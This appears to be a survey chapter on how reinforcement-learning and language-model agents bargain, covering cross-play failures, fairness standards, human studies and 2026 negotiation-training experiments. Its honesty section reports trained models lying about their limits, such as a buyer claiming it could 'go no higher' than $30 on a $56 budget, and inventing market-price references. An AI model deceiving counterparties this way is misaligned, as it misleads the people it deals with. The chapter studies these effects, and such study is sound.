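Suppose two training runs use the same game with several rounds and no discounting. In run 1, both players learn to expect half the pie. In run 2, player 1 learns to expect 0.7 of the pie and player 2 to expect 0.3. The players in each run always reach agreement. The table shows the results when a researcher pairs players from different runs.

| | Player 2 from run 1 (expects 0.5) | Player 2 from run 2 (expects 0.3) |
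|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run 1 (expects 0.5) | Deal | Deal |
| Player 1 from run 2 (expects 0.7) | No deal | Deal |

In the pair that fails to agree, player 1 offers 0.3 of the pie, player 2 refuses and offers half, and player 1 refuses that too. They continue until the deadline because the shares they expect add up to 1.2 pies. In the opposite mixed pair, the expected shares add up to only 0.8, so player 2 accepts the first offer.

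*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines self-play and cross-play as the average performance of agents trained together and separately, respectively. The separately trained agents need not differ in design. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) points out that the same algorithm can produce agents with different offering conventions when only the random seed changes.

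In a one-round game between a proposer from one run and a responder from another, the offer falls short of the responder's threshold with probability (1 − t)/2, where t is the chance that two runs settle on the same split. If 85% of pairs settle on half and 15% on 0.3, roughly the proportions among the Q-learners, about 13% of first meetings would fail. The failure rate would approach one half among learners whose splits almost never coincide. Q-learners might recover after a failure, since their next choices depend on the last round, but an agent with one fixed offer would not.

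### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Separately trained agents can also disagree because their designers gave them different standards of fairness. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert, and both get nothing if they choose differently. In the third row of the table, the players let a coin toss decide which concert they both attend.

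| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared coin toss | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Bach gives the largest total, Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most, and the coin toss gives the largest product, which is the Nash bargaining solution. All three standards are impartial between the players, but an agent trained to maximise the total and one trained to protect the worse-off player would choose different concerts every time and earn nothing. With a single pie that both sides value equally, impartial standards all allow an even split, so this kind of disagreement can arise only if there is some asymmetry between the sides.

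The researchers trained agents in four repeated games. In two of them, including the prisoner's dilemma, only one outcome counts as cooperation, and separately trained agents typically still cooperated. In the other two, both asymmetric bargaining games, performance fell slightly when separately trained agents pursued the same standard and sharply when they pursued different ones.

The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable standards instead of one. When such an agent detects that its partner is following a different standard, it draws again from its own set, and it punishes the partner only for behaviour that fits no standard in the set. In the concert game, pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common. But a flexible agent follows whichever of its acceptable standards its partner insists on. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a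 trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability. A responder that will take either 0.5 or 0.3 reaches more deals, but gives proposers a reason to insist on 0.3. The experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards, which real negotiators usually keep private.

### Deal or No Deal and training against a population

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the items, chosen so that the whole pool is worth 10 points to either player. They alternate proposals for up to ten turns. Delay doesn't reduce the payoffs, but both players get zero without a deal. Giving everything to one player produces a total of 10 points, and a higher total requires giving items to the player who values them more.

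In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) trained agents for this game without human data and then tested them with people. They trained one group in ordinary self-play, and the best agent in that group used a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning.

For the other agents, the researchers built up a population of policies:

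1. Each player starts with one policy, such as choosing at random.
2. The policies play each other, and a table records their average payoffs.
3. A rule selects a mixture of policies from the table.
4. Each player trains a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture and adds it to the population. The process then returns to step 2.

The opponents stay fixed while a new policy trains, which avoids the problem of ordinary self-play, where the opponent changes as the policy learns. The opponents also differ from one another, so the new policy cannot rely on one partner's convention.

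One rule for step 3 selects the mixture that maximises the Nash product, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u is a player's average payoff and d is its payoff without a deal. The algorithm gradually increases the logarithm of this product, so each extra point for a player counts in proportion to 1/(u − d). If the players earn 8 and 2 with d = 0, an extra point for the second player counts four times as much as one for the first. In a three-player game about trading coloured chips, this rule brought the agents closest to outcomes where no player could gain without another losing.

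Li and colleagues tried 16 mixture rules for Deal or No Deal and chose four population agents for the human study. Three used a rule that spreads weight widely over the policies, subject to an equilibrium condition, and the fourth weighted all policies equally, so none used the bargaining solution in step 3. Before each move, these agents simulated 300 possible continuations, guessing the other side's private values and which policy in the population it resembled. Two of the agents scored the continuations by the Nash product, which is the product of both players' payoffs. Such an agent prefers a deal that gives it 5 and its partner 6 to one that gives it 7 and its partner 3, because 30 is larger than 21.

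### The agents against each other

The researchers simulated games between every pair in a pool of 113 agents, tossing a coin to decide who moved first. They picked two competitive agents that earned a lot against strong opponents, a cooperative agent that produced high combined payoffs, and a fair agent whose payoffs were close to its partners'. The cooperative and fair agents were the two that used the Nash product. The self-play agent was the fifth. Each entry in the table below is the row agent's average payoff.

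| Agent | Against self-play | Against competitive 1 | Against competitive 2 | Against fair | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 4.85 | 4.98 | 5.02 | 6.96 | 7.05 |
| Competitive 1 | 3.75 | 4.97 | 4.66 | 6.70 | 7.19 |
| Competitive 2 | 3.20 | 5.30 | 5.04 | 6.86 | 6.84 |
| Fair | 5.47 | 4.43 | 4.19 | 6.52 | 6.59 |
| Cooperative | 5.63 | 4.43 | 4.32 | 6.64 | 6.67 |

The self-play agent and its copy earned 9.70 points together, less than the 10 they would have earned if one had taken every item. They must have failed to reach some deals, given items to the side that valued them less, or both. The cooperative agent and its copy earned 13.34 points together.

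The agents could have earned equal average payoffs in self-play without splitting the items evenly, because each agent played both roles. A convention that always favoured the first player would give the same averages. Such a convention is plausible because, in the simpler game without discounting, whoever makes the last offer can take everything.

All five agents earned more against the cooperative and fair agents than against either competitive agent. The self-play agent earned 2.2 points more against the cooperative agent than against its own copy, so its low payoff in self-play came largely from its partner.

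### The agents against people

In the human study, 129 people each played five games, one against each agent, and earned $0.10 per point. People in a separate group played against each other.

| Agent | Person earned | Agent earned | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
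| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |
| Another person | 6.93 | – | 6.93 |

The self-play agent had the highest payoff of the five agents, although its 95% confidence interval, 5.93 to 7.06, overlaps with those of the cooperative and fair agents. Li and colleagues suggest that it did so by aggressively reducing what people earned. That can't be the whole explanation, because people earned even less against the first competitive agent, which also earned less than the self-play agent. All five agents earned less when playing people than people earned when playing each other.

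The fair agent was the only one whose average combined payoff with a person came close to that of two people playing each other. But people earned 1.41 points more than it did, the largest gap in the table. The researchers had chosen it because its payoffs differed little from those of other trained agents it played, but on average this was not true when it played people. An agent that maximises the product of the two payoffs will give up some of its own payoff for a larger gain to its partner, and a human partner need not do the same.

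People reached a deal in 96.2% of the games with agents and 99.8% of the games with each other, but these figures leave out games that ran past a two-minute limit, which were about 15% of the games with agents and 6% of those between people. The agents paused for about ten seconds before each move, which may partly explain why more of their games ran over. Games with a stubborn agent would also tend to last longer, so the exclusions could hide some failures to agree.

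### Training against a tougher partner

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, studied a version of Deal or No Deal in which the players negotiate in written English. The standard method trains a model to imitate human dialogues, then trains one copy with reinforcement learning against a frozen copy. About 80% of the human dialogues end in a deal, so the frozen copy agrees too readily. In one example, the frozen copy accepted two books that were worth nothing to it, while the trained agent took a hat and three balls worth 8 points. The trained agent could have given up the hat, worth 7 to its partner, in exchange for the books and still earned 8.

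The researchers trained six agents by combining two rewards with three frozen partners. One reward was the agent's own points. The other, which they called fair, was

own points − 0.75 × (difference between the two players' points).

When a single pie of size 1 is divided, a responder with this reward gets s − 0.75(1 − 2s) from accepting an offer of s below half. This amount is negative when s is below 0.3, so the responder should refuse such offers even in the last round. A proposer with the same reward does best by offering half. The reward therefore builds in both fair offers and credible refusals.

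The partner was either the imitation model, an agent trained with the selfish reward, or an agent trained with the fair one. A dialogue that reached 20 messages counted as no deal. About 100 people then negotiated with each agent.

| Reward | Training partner | Person earned | Agent earned | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6.0% |
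| Fair | Selfish | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5.2% |
| Selfish | Imitation | 4.70 | 5.58 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 6.18 | 5.90 | 9.7% |

Training a selfish agent against another selfish agent halved its failure rate. It earned fewer points per completed deal than the standard selfish agent (6.54 compared with 6.96), but it completed more deals and so earned slightly more overall. It had learned to concede because its uncompromising training partner let negotiations fail. For agents with the fair reward, the choice of training partner made little difference.

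This selfish agent had the highest joint payoff, but the six agents' own payoffs did not differ significantly, and two of the fair agents scored slightly higher on that measure. Chawla and colleagues call the selfish agent superior to the others, but the experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that an agent can learn to compromise without any reward for its partner's success.

The differences were much larger against agents. The standard selfish agent earned 8.67 against the fair agent trained with the imitation model. It earned 1.07 against its own copy, because the two usually kept repeating their demands. The selfish agent trained with a selfish partner earned 5.88 against its own copy.

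### How a hardliner fares in a mixed field

An agent's average score depends on which opponents the researcher includes. Averaging over every opponent can favour an agent that is good at exploiting weak ones. Li and Wellman instead treat the choice of training algorithm as a move in a meta-game. They tabulate the algorithms' payoffs against each other, find an equilibrium mixture and measure how far each algorithm's payoff against that mixture falls short of the equilibrium payoff. They also repeat the calculation with different samples of training runs, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result.

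*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, applies the same approach to language models that divide items they value differently. It treats each model as a strategy that turns a description of the bargaining problem into behaviour. The strategies compared also include extreme heuristics and policies derived by reinforcement learning, and the paper uses the equilibria to identify which strategies do well against one another.

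Chawla and colleagues' six agents allow a similar calculation, with the standard selfish agent as the hardliner. Their payoff table has an equilibrium made up of three agents:

- 57% fair agents trained against a fair partner
- 30% selfish agents trained against a selfish partner
- 13% hardliners

Each type earns about 6.25 on average. A single hardliner entering a field with no others would earn about 7.0, more than anyone else. If hardliners made up 30% of the field, they would earn only 5.2, while the other two types would earn around 6. Hardliners survive because they exploit the other types, but they remain a minority because they do very badly against each other. Hardliners and altruists coexisted for the same reasons in the four-type evolutionary model until rational agents arrived.

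Li and colleagues' five agents likewise have at least two equilibria. In one, every agent is the second competitive agent, which earns 5.04 against its own copy, though a self-play agent would earn 5.02 against it and the difference is too small to trust. The other is a mixture of about one third self-play agents and two thirds cooperative ones, where each agent earns about 6.3. How successful an agent looks therefore depends on which other agents are already common.

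*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports on more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 language models. More capable models created more total value for the two sides and also took more of it from weaker partners.

### An agent trained on human bargaining

Green and Plunkett (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explain why self-play works well in chess but unreliably in bargaining. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent. Bargaining has no such guarantee, because a strategy that does well with one partner may reach no deal with another. They therefore trained an agent to exploit one particular kind of partner, people on eBay.

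The agent negotiates in eBay listings where the seller posts a price and each side can make up to three offers. It needed millions of negotiations to learn, too many to carry out on eBay, so it trained by bargaining with a simulator. The simulator is a neural network trained on a large set of real negotiations to imitate human buyers and sellers.

Green and Plunkett (2022), in *The Science of the Deal*, report that the agent, as a buyer, opens lower and bargains for longer than human buyers do. Simple strategies based on its behaviour buy more items than people do, at lower prices.

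As a seller, the agent rejects most first offers, particularly those that ask for only a small discount. Such an offer suggests that the buyer would pay more, and human buyers often respond to the refusal by paying the full price. No single acceptance threshold can describe this seller, because a higher offer can make a refusal more likely. This tactic might not last in self-play, where a learning buyer could stop opening with high offers. The simulated buyers never change, but real buyers could adapt, and the agent's advantage would probably shrink if they did and many sellers used the agent.

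The simulator also limits what the agent can learn. Green and Plunkett note that eBay users can attach messages to their offers, but the data record only whether a message was present. Because people almost never offer $0, the simulator cannot reliably predict responses to such an offer, and the researchers restricted the agent to offers that are common in the data.

An agent learns from its training partners how often low offers succeed and what tends to follow a refusal. An agent trained with partners that accept nearly anything learns to make greedy offers, while one trained with partners that walk away learns to concede, even if its reward is entirely selfish. Chawla and colleagues' fair agents depended less on their training partners because their reward already favoured compromise. The eBay agent's low opening offers suit patient human sellers, but they could fail against an agent that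 has learned to walk away from the first low offer.

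## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to bargain

Chawla and colleagues' agents first learned to imitate people, and their training partners influenced whether they later learned to insist or to compromise. In 2026 several groups ran similar experiments with larger language models, rewarding them mainly for their own profit. Most of the models demanded more and conceded less after training, which usually earned them more against opponents that did not learn. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) also trained one model to play both sides. It came to favour the seller and reached fewer deals than before training.

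### Starting from a model that already talks

Unlike Chang's networks, which had to learn everything by playing, a language model begins with habits from human writing and from later training as a helpful assistant, and these can make it a poor bargainer. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found that the opening offers of a buyer untrained in bargaining averaged 96% of the most it could pay, and that 62% of its opening messages revealed that limit or its budget. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe a similarly untrained buyer with $56 to spend that opened at $50 and went straight to $56 when the seller asked for $60.

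Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model negotiates over the same item several times with the same private limits, and the algorithm compares each reward R with the others in the group:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If the model earns 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 of the pie in four negotiations, the mean is 0.3 and the values of A are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. As with Chang's networks, training makes choices with a positive A more likely and choices with a negative A less likely.

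The algorithm can credit a refusal for a better price later in the same negotiation, but it also credits every other sentence the model wrote along the way. An invented reason can therefore become more common without having influenced the price. The algorithm also can't reinforce something the model never tries. Hua and colleagues, who used an older method with a critic like Chang's, had this problem in a game based on Craigslist listings. Reinforcement learning alone did not improve the buyer because the buyer rarely tried a low opening price, so they first trained it to imitate examples.

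During training, the opponent can be frozen or can learn at the same time. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried both. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) used a frozen opponent in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, partly because two learners that adapt to each other can end up in degenerate equilibria.

### Two prices in every round

In their game, a buyer and a seller negotiate over an item such as a kilogram of rice. Each has a walk-away price, which is the most the buyer should pay or the least the seller should take. The pie is the gap between these two prices and is always positive. In every round, both sides submit a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they try again, for up to six rounds in the tests of untrained models. The pie doesn't shrink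 from round to round, and both sides get nothing if they never agree.

This is close to alternating offers, but each price is both an offer and an acceptance threshold. A buyer who bids $1.80 also rejects any ask above $1.80. As in Zheng and colleagues' game, where both sides also chose simultaneously, every price between the limits is a Nash equilibrium of a single round, so an uneven split does not show that play was irrational. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, which here is the price halfway between the limits, as their benchmark. They report that preliminary runs with alternating offers gave qualitatively similar results.

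The researchers varied whether both sides, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither knew the other's limit. An uninformed agent knew only the range from which that limit was drawn. They tested five untrained models, each playing against itself, with 80 negotiations per condition. In every condition, at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal. When both sides knew each other's limits, buyers got between 50% and 56% of the pie.

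When only one side was informed, the uninformed side got the larger share. Buyers got 58–70% of the pie when only the seller was informed, and 32–37% when only the buyer was. Theory predicts the opposite, because an informed seller can name a price just below the buyer's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side conceded towards the other side's extreme opening offer. One possible reason is that an uninformed buyer may bid near the bottom of the seller's range, below the true limit, while an informed seller knows that asking for more than the buyer's limit should fail.

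### Training one side

The researchers trained a different model, Qwen3-8B, in games of up to four rounds. They trained it as a buyer against a frozen, untrained seller in games where only the buyer was informed, and as a seller with the roles reversed. The reward was the trained side's share of the pie, or zero if there was no deal. They used GRPO and a variant called CISPO, which limits the size of updates differently.

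The table shows how the trained agents differed from untrained ones in the condition they had trained in. Price runs from 0 at the seller's limit to 1 at the buyer's, profit is a fraction of the pie, and honesty is a score from 0 to 4.

| Trained side | Method | Price in completed deals | Own profit | Own honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
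| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller's average price was 1.025, slightly above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer earned 63% of the pie against an untrained seller, but against the CISPO seller it lost an amount equal to 3% of the pie, which it could have avoided by refusing the offer.

Training the seller also lowered the deal rate, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and by 28 with CISPO. The CISPO seller got higher prices but earned less overall because it lost so many deals. The researchers had replaced each reward with its rank among 16 negotiations, which may have encouraged the seller to demand too much. Suppose a seller can demand 0.7 of the pie or take half, which the buyer always accepts. The larger demand gives a higher average profit only if it succeeds more than 5 times in 7. It gives a higher average rank if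 it succeeds more than half the time, because ranks ignore the size of the loss when it fails. When the researchers trained the buyer without ranks, its effect on prices shrank by between 0.06 and 0.09. They did not run this test on the seller, whose training had lowered the deal rate.

The trained sellers, which had always known the buyer's limit in training, also did badly when neither side knew the other's limit. The GRPO seller earned 0.10 less than an untrained seller and the CISPO seller 0.28 less, although both got higher prices when they reached a deal.

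### Training both sides together

In joint self-play, a single trained model played both roles in all four information conditions. The next table shows how prices in completed deals differed from those in deals between two untrained agents. Each cell gives the GRPO result, then the CISPO result.

| | Both informed | Only seller informed | Only buyer informed | Neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
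| Trained buyer, untrained seller | −0.03, −0.06 | −0.08, −0.12 | −0.01, −0.05 | −0.05, −0.09 |
| Untrained buyer, trained seller | +0.12, +0.11 | +0.09, +0.09 | +0.23, +0.24 | +0.18, +0.27 |
| Both trained | +0.07, +0.06 | +0.01, −0.04 | +0.19, +0.22 | +0.15, +0.23 |

The model learned to push the price down as a buyer and up as a seller, but it usually pushed harder as a seller. With both sides trained, prices rose in every condition except the one where only the seller was informed. The game's rules are the same for both sides, so the seller's advantage must come from something else, such as the model's habits, the written descriptions of the two characters or chance during training.

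Every deal realises the whole pie whatever the price, so total welfare, as a fraction of the pie, equals the deal rate. When both sides were trained by CISPO and only the buyer was informed, welfare fell from 0.90 to 0.83, as the seller gained 0.15 and the buyer lost 0.22. When neither was informed, welfare fell by 0.08. The largest fall in welfare, 0.14, occurred when the jointly trained CISPO seller faced an untrained buyer.

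An example with a bag of salt shows how a seller's overreaching causes this. The buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. Before training, the buyer bid its full $6.17, the seller asked $5.50, and they traded at $5.84. After joint training, the buyer opened at $5.50 and the seller at $7.00. They traded in the next round at $6.50, so the buyer had bid above its limit. It lost $0.33 and the seller gained $1.98, which left total welfare at $1.65, the same as before training. If the buyer had kept to its limit, the whole $1.65 would have been lost unless the seller came down to $6.17 or less in time. An ask above the buyer's limit therefore either exploits a buyer that overpays or blocks the deal, and only blocked deals lower total welfare.

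### What the honesty scores measure

Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated how truthful each agent was about its limit. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 2 meant withholding information without misleading, and 4 meant being helpful even against the agent's own interest. The untrained agents with an information advantage averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In a negotiation over bread where neither side was informed, a seller with a limit of $1.32 said it couldn't go below $2.30, and the buyer paid that price.

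Training lowered the honesty scores, although the reward did not include honesty. When both sides used the jointly trained model and neither was informed, the seller's score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. The buyer's score fell by 0.12 with CISPO and did not change detectably with GRPO.

However, the judge saw the prices as well as the messages, so part of the drop may reflect harder bargaining. In the salt example, the messages were equally bland before and after training, but the seller's score went from 2 to 0, even though asking $7.00 is not in itself a lie about its limit. When the researchers trained only the buyer with CISPO, the frozen seller's honesty score still fell by 0.10 and 0.12 in the two conditions where the judge rated it. Rating the messages with the prices removed would help separate false statements from aggressive prices.

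The other studies contain more direct evidence of false statements. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer told a seller that it could "go no higher" than $30 when its budget was $56. In Hua and colleagues' Craigslist game, the share of the buyer's messages that mentioned market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The game supplied no such information, so the model had invented some of these references. They became more common while the model was learning to imitate examples, before any training for profit.

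### Training against other opponents

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained language models of four sizes as sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten issues. The next table compares their set-up with three others. Hua and colleagues do not identify the opponents they used.

| Study | Trained agent | Training opponent | Reward without a deal | Opponents in testing |
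|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30B buyer | Frozen copy of the starting model | 0 | The same seller, GPT-5.4, hostile characters |
| Bergemann and colleagues | 8B and 14B, both roles | Frozen GPT-4.1 | 0 for profit, plus points for format and consistency | GPT-4.1, o3-mini |
| Hua and colleagues | 4B, in six games | Not identified | Usually 0 | Three, not identified |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | 2.3B to 31B sellers | Frozen GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini | −0.3 | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Terra |

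All four rewards increase with the agent's own payoff, but they encourage different amounts of risk. In the one-round game with offers of 0.1 and 0.5, Tabacof and Joglekar's penalty for disagreement would raise the break-even acceptance rate for low offers from 56% to 67%. In three of their games, Hua and colleagues used a reward curve that is steepest around a fair and efficient agreement. If that agreement gave the agent half, the curve would make demanding 0.7 slightly more attractive than a reward proportional to the payoff would, because the demand would break even at a success rate of 65% instead of 71%.

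How the reward treats losses also matters. Liu and colleagues gave their buyer −1 for proposing a price above its budget, and the share of negotiations in which it did so fell from 10.35% to 0.10%. Bergemann and colleagues set the profit reward to zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss. Their 8B seller initially agreed to a losing price in 4% of negotiations where no profitable deal existed. Training it to imitate examples reduced this to 0.5% or less, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 4% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini.

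### Lower openings and more refusals

Liu and colleagues' buyer first learned to make very low opening offers, and between training iterations 12 and 20 they were so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. It then raised its opening offers and recovered its deal rate, and later lowered the offers again without losing deals. On one item, the buyer opened at $50 and paid $56 before training, and opened at $10 and paid $30 after it.

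The deadlock resembles the collapse in Chang's three-issue game, but here the seller was frozen, so it could not have been learning to threaten. Liu and colleagues attribute the later success of low openings to better persuasion. They do not report a test without messages, so the buyer may instead have learned which sequence of prices this seller would accept.

In Hua and colleagues' Craigslist game, where the buyer had a target price below the listing price, the untrained buyer opened below its target in only 3% of games. That share rose to 71% after imitation training and 78% after reinforcement learning. With a listing price of $275 and a target of $209, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained buyer opened at $150, moved to $165, rejected $250 and paid $190.

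Explicit rejections made up only 0–3% of the untrained model's actions. After training they reached about 14% in Deal or No Deal and 20% in a game about employment contracts, usually with a counteroffer or an explanation. Firm phrases such as "final offer" also became more common in three of the four games where the researchers measured them:

| Game | Firm messages before training | Firm messages after training |
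|---|---|---|
| Camping supplies | 1% | 11% |
| Deal or No Deal | 2% | 2% |
| Craigslist | 3% | 23% |
| Employment contract | 2% | 43% |

Deal or No Deal shows that a model can learn to refuse offers without learning to sound firm. As in Chang's games, a refusal can lead to a better deal later in the same negotiation, so training a model only for profit can reward refusal.

Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers always spoke first. When trained at the higher of the two learning rates tested at every model size, the 31B seller went from naming contract terms in its first message in 26% of negotiations to nearly 100%, and the 12B seller went from 2% to 77%. Those opening terms would have given the sellers a payoff of about 0.75 on a scale from their worst to their best contract, and the deals they reached were worth about 0.13 less. The 4.5B seller improved the most at that learning rate but named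 terms in its first message in only 21% of negotiations, so specific opening demands were not necessary for improvement.

### Agreement rates and profit

Tougher bargaining did not always reduce agreement. Against the kind of seller it had trained with, Liu and colleagues' buyer raised its deal rate from 73% to 92% and its average reward from 0.01 to 0.77. Tabacof and Joglekar's 12B and 31B sellers kept deal rates of at least 99.8% after their main training runs. In a scheduling game, however, Hua and colleagues' trained agent arranged a meeting in 74% of cases, compared with 92% for a model trained on a different game. The agent got its best available time in 38% of cases, up from 16%.

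Bergemann and colleagues trained language models to bargain through alternating offers, first by imitating negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the pie in completed deals but often reduced the deal rate, and reinforcement learning largely reversed both changes. The 14B seller's deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 49% after imitation, then rose to 99% after reinforcement learning.

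Bergemann and colleagues say that the reward favours closing deals over holding out for good terms. Closing more deals was probably more profitable for this seller. After imitation, it kept at most 68% of the pie in completed deals and closed 49% of negotiations, so it averaged no more than 34% of the pie per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, it kept 40% in completed deals and also averaged 40% across all negotiations.

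The drop in the 8B buyer's share after reinforcement learning is harder to explain. After imitation, the buyer kept 41% of the pie when it reached a deal, which it did in 70% of negotiations, so it averaged about 28% across all negotiations. After reinforcement learning it kept only 20%, so it would have earned less even with a deal every time. The reward for profit should have discouraged this change. Points for format and consistency made up as much as 1.5 of the maximum reward of 2.5, which may have weakened the incentive to hold out for a larger share. Alternatively, the training may have failed to find the more profitable strategy.

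### Facing new opponents

The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues kept part of its advantage against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not trained against. It reached a deal in 75% of games, with an average reward of 0.41. GPT-5.4 in the buyer's role had a higher deal rate, 91%, but an average reward of only 0.18. The trained buyer's reward fell to 0.12 against a version of the original seller instructed to refuse nearly every offer.

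After imitation training, Bergemann and colleagues' models also earned more when bargaining against o3-mini. The 8B buyer's share of the pie in completed deals rose from 11% before training to 36% after imitation, then fell to 12% after reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1.

Tabacof and Joglekar trained one 2.3B seller at ten times the basic learning rate. Its score against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same model family as the training buyers, was 0.112 higher than the untrained seller's. Against Claude Sonnet 5, its score was 0.012 lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. An average over opponents would have hidden this failure to improve. In the negotiations it lost, the seller kept making counteroffers without conceding.

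Hua and colleagues tested transfer between games. Training on Craigslist raised the buyer's payoff in another price-bargaining game from 0.17 to 0.49, but training on scheduling lowered the payoff on Craigslist from 0.32 to 0.17. Learning to protect one's interests in one game therefore does not necessarily help in another.

### Reward, self-play or starting model

The clearest evidence about the profit reward comes from comparing a model before and after it trains against a frozen opponent. Liu and colleagues used no imitation stage, so the lower openings developed under their reward alone. But the reward alone does not determine the outcome. Tabacof and Joglekar used the same reward and starting models at two learning rates. At the lower rate, the buyer lost about nine tenths as much as the 12B and 31B sellers gained. At the higher rate, the buyer lost only about half as much as the sellers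 gained, and the two sides' combined payoff rose.

It is harder to attribute the lost deals in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment to self-play, because training only the seller reduced deal rates at least as much. Joint training reduced them by 4 to 16 percentage points in the affected conditions, compared with 13 and 28 for the seller trained alone. When only the seller was informed, the seller trained alone raised prices against an untrained buyer by 0.35 or 0.47, while the jointly trained seller raised them by 0.09. Facing a partner that also learned may even have made the model less aggressive.

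This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-play either. The jointly trained model used one set of weights to practise both roles under all four information conditions, while the seller trained alone practised one role under one condition. A better experiment would train separate buyer and seller weights on the same mix of games and freeze the partner in half of the runs. It would also show whether sharing weights contributes to odd results such as a buyer bidding above its own limit.

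The effect of the starting model is also uncertain. Tabacof and Joglekar's untrained 12B seller scored 0.525, more than the best 2.3B seller scored after training. At the basic learning rate, larger models also gained more from training. But the two smaller models have a different design from the two larger ones, and the researchers trained each size only once at each learning rate.

The results depend on the opponents' habits as well as the trained model's, as they did for Chawla and colleagues' agents. None of these studies reports pairing a buyer and a seller that were trained separately for profit. Two such agents could keep refusing each other's offers until the deadline.

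## Acceptance thresholds measured in language-model agents

Whether two separately trained agents can agree depends on the lowest offer each will accept. An outsider can see which offers an agent accepted or rejected, but not the threshold itself. A competition in August 2026 produced enough bargaining games to estimate thresholds for thousands of opponents. Offers of exactly half were accepted much more often than slightly lower ones, so even a selfish proposer often had reason to split evenly. It is harder to tell whether the opponents' thresholds came from training against other agents, from human writing or from instructions.

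### Estimating a threshold from yes-or-no answers

Suppose a proposer offers 0.40 in round 1, 0.44 in round 3 and 0.48 in round 5, stopping if the responder accepts.

| Responder's answers | Its threshold |
|---|---|
| Rejects 0.40 and 0.44, accepts 0.48 | Above 0.44, at most 0.48 |
| Accepts 0.40 | At most 0.40 |
| Rejects all three | Above 0.48 |

A responder's acceptance threshold lies above the largest offer it rejects and at or below the smallest offer it accepts. If a responder rejects 0.48 and later accepts 0.44, no single threshold fits both decisions.

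Some of these ranges are open at one end, so a researcher can't simply average their midpoints. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, instead assumed that thresholds follow a logistic distribution,

F(τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(τ − μ)/σ)),

where F(τ) is the share of responders with a threshold of τ or less, μ is the median and σ sets the spread. With μ = 0.45 and σ = 0.05, the chance of a threshold between 0.44 and 0.48 is F(0.48) − F(0.44), or about 20%. With μ = 0.60 it is only 4%, so the answers in the first row favour the lower median. The method chooses the values that make all the observed ranges most probable together. Each game contributes one range, so an opponent that refuses ten offers counts no more than one that refuses once.

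Researchers who can run a model themselves have simpler ways to measure its acceptance threshold. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats each ultimatum game 100 times and uses the lowest offer that the model accepts more than half the time as the threshold. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) asks the model for the smallest part of $100 it would accept. Asking is quicker, but a model may behave differently when it faces an offer.

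### The GLEE games

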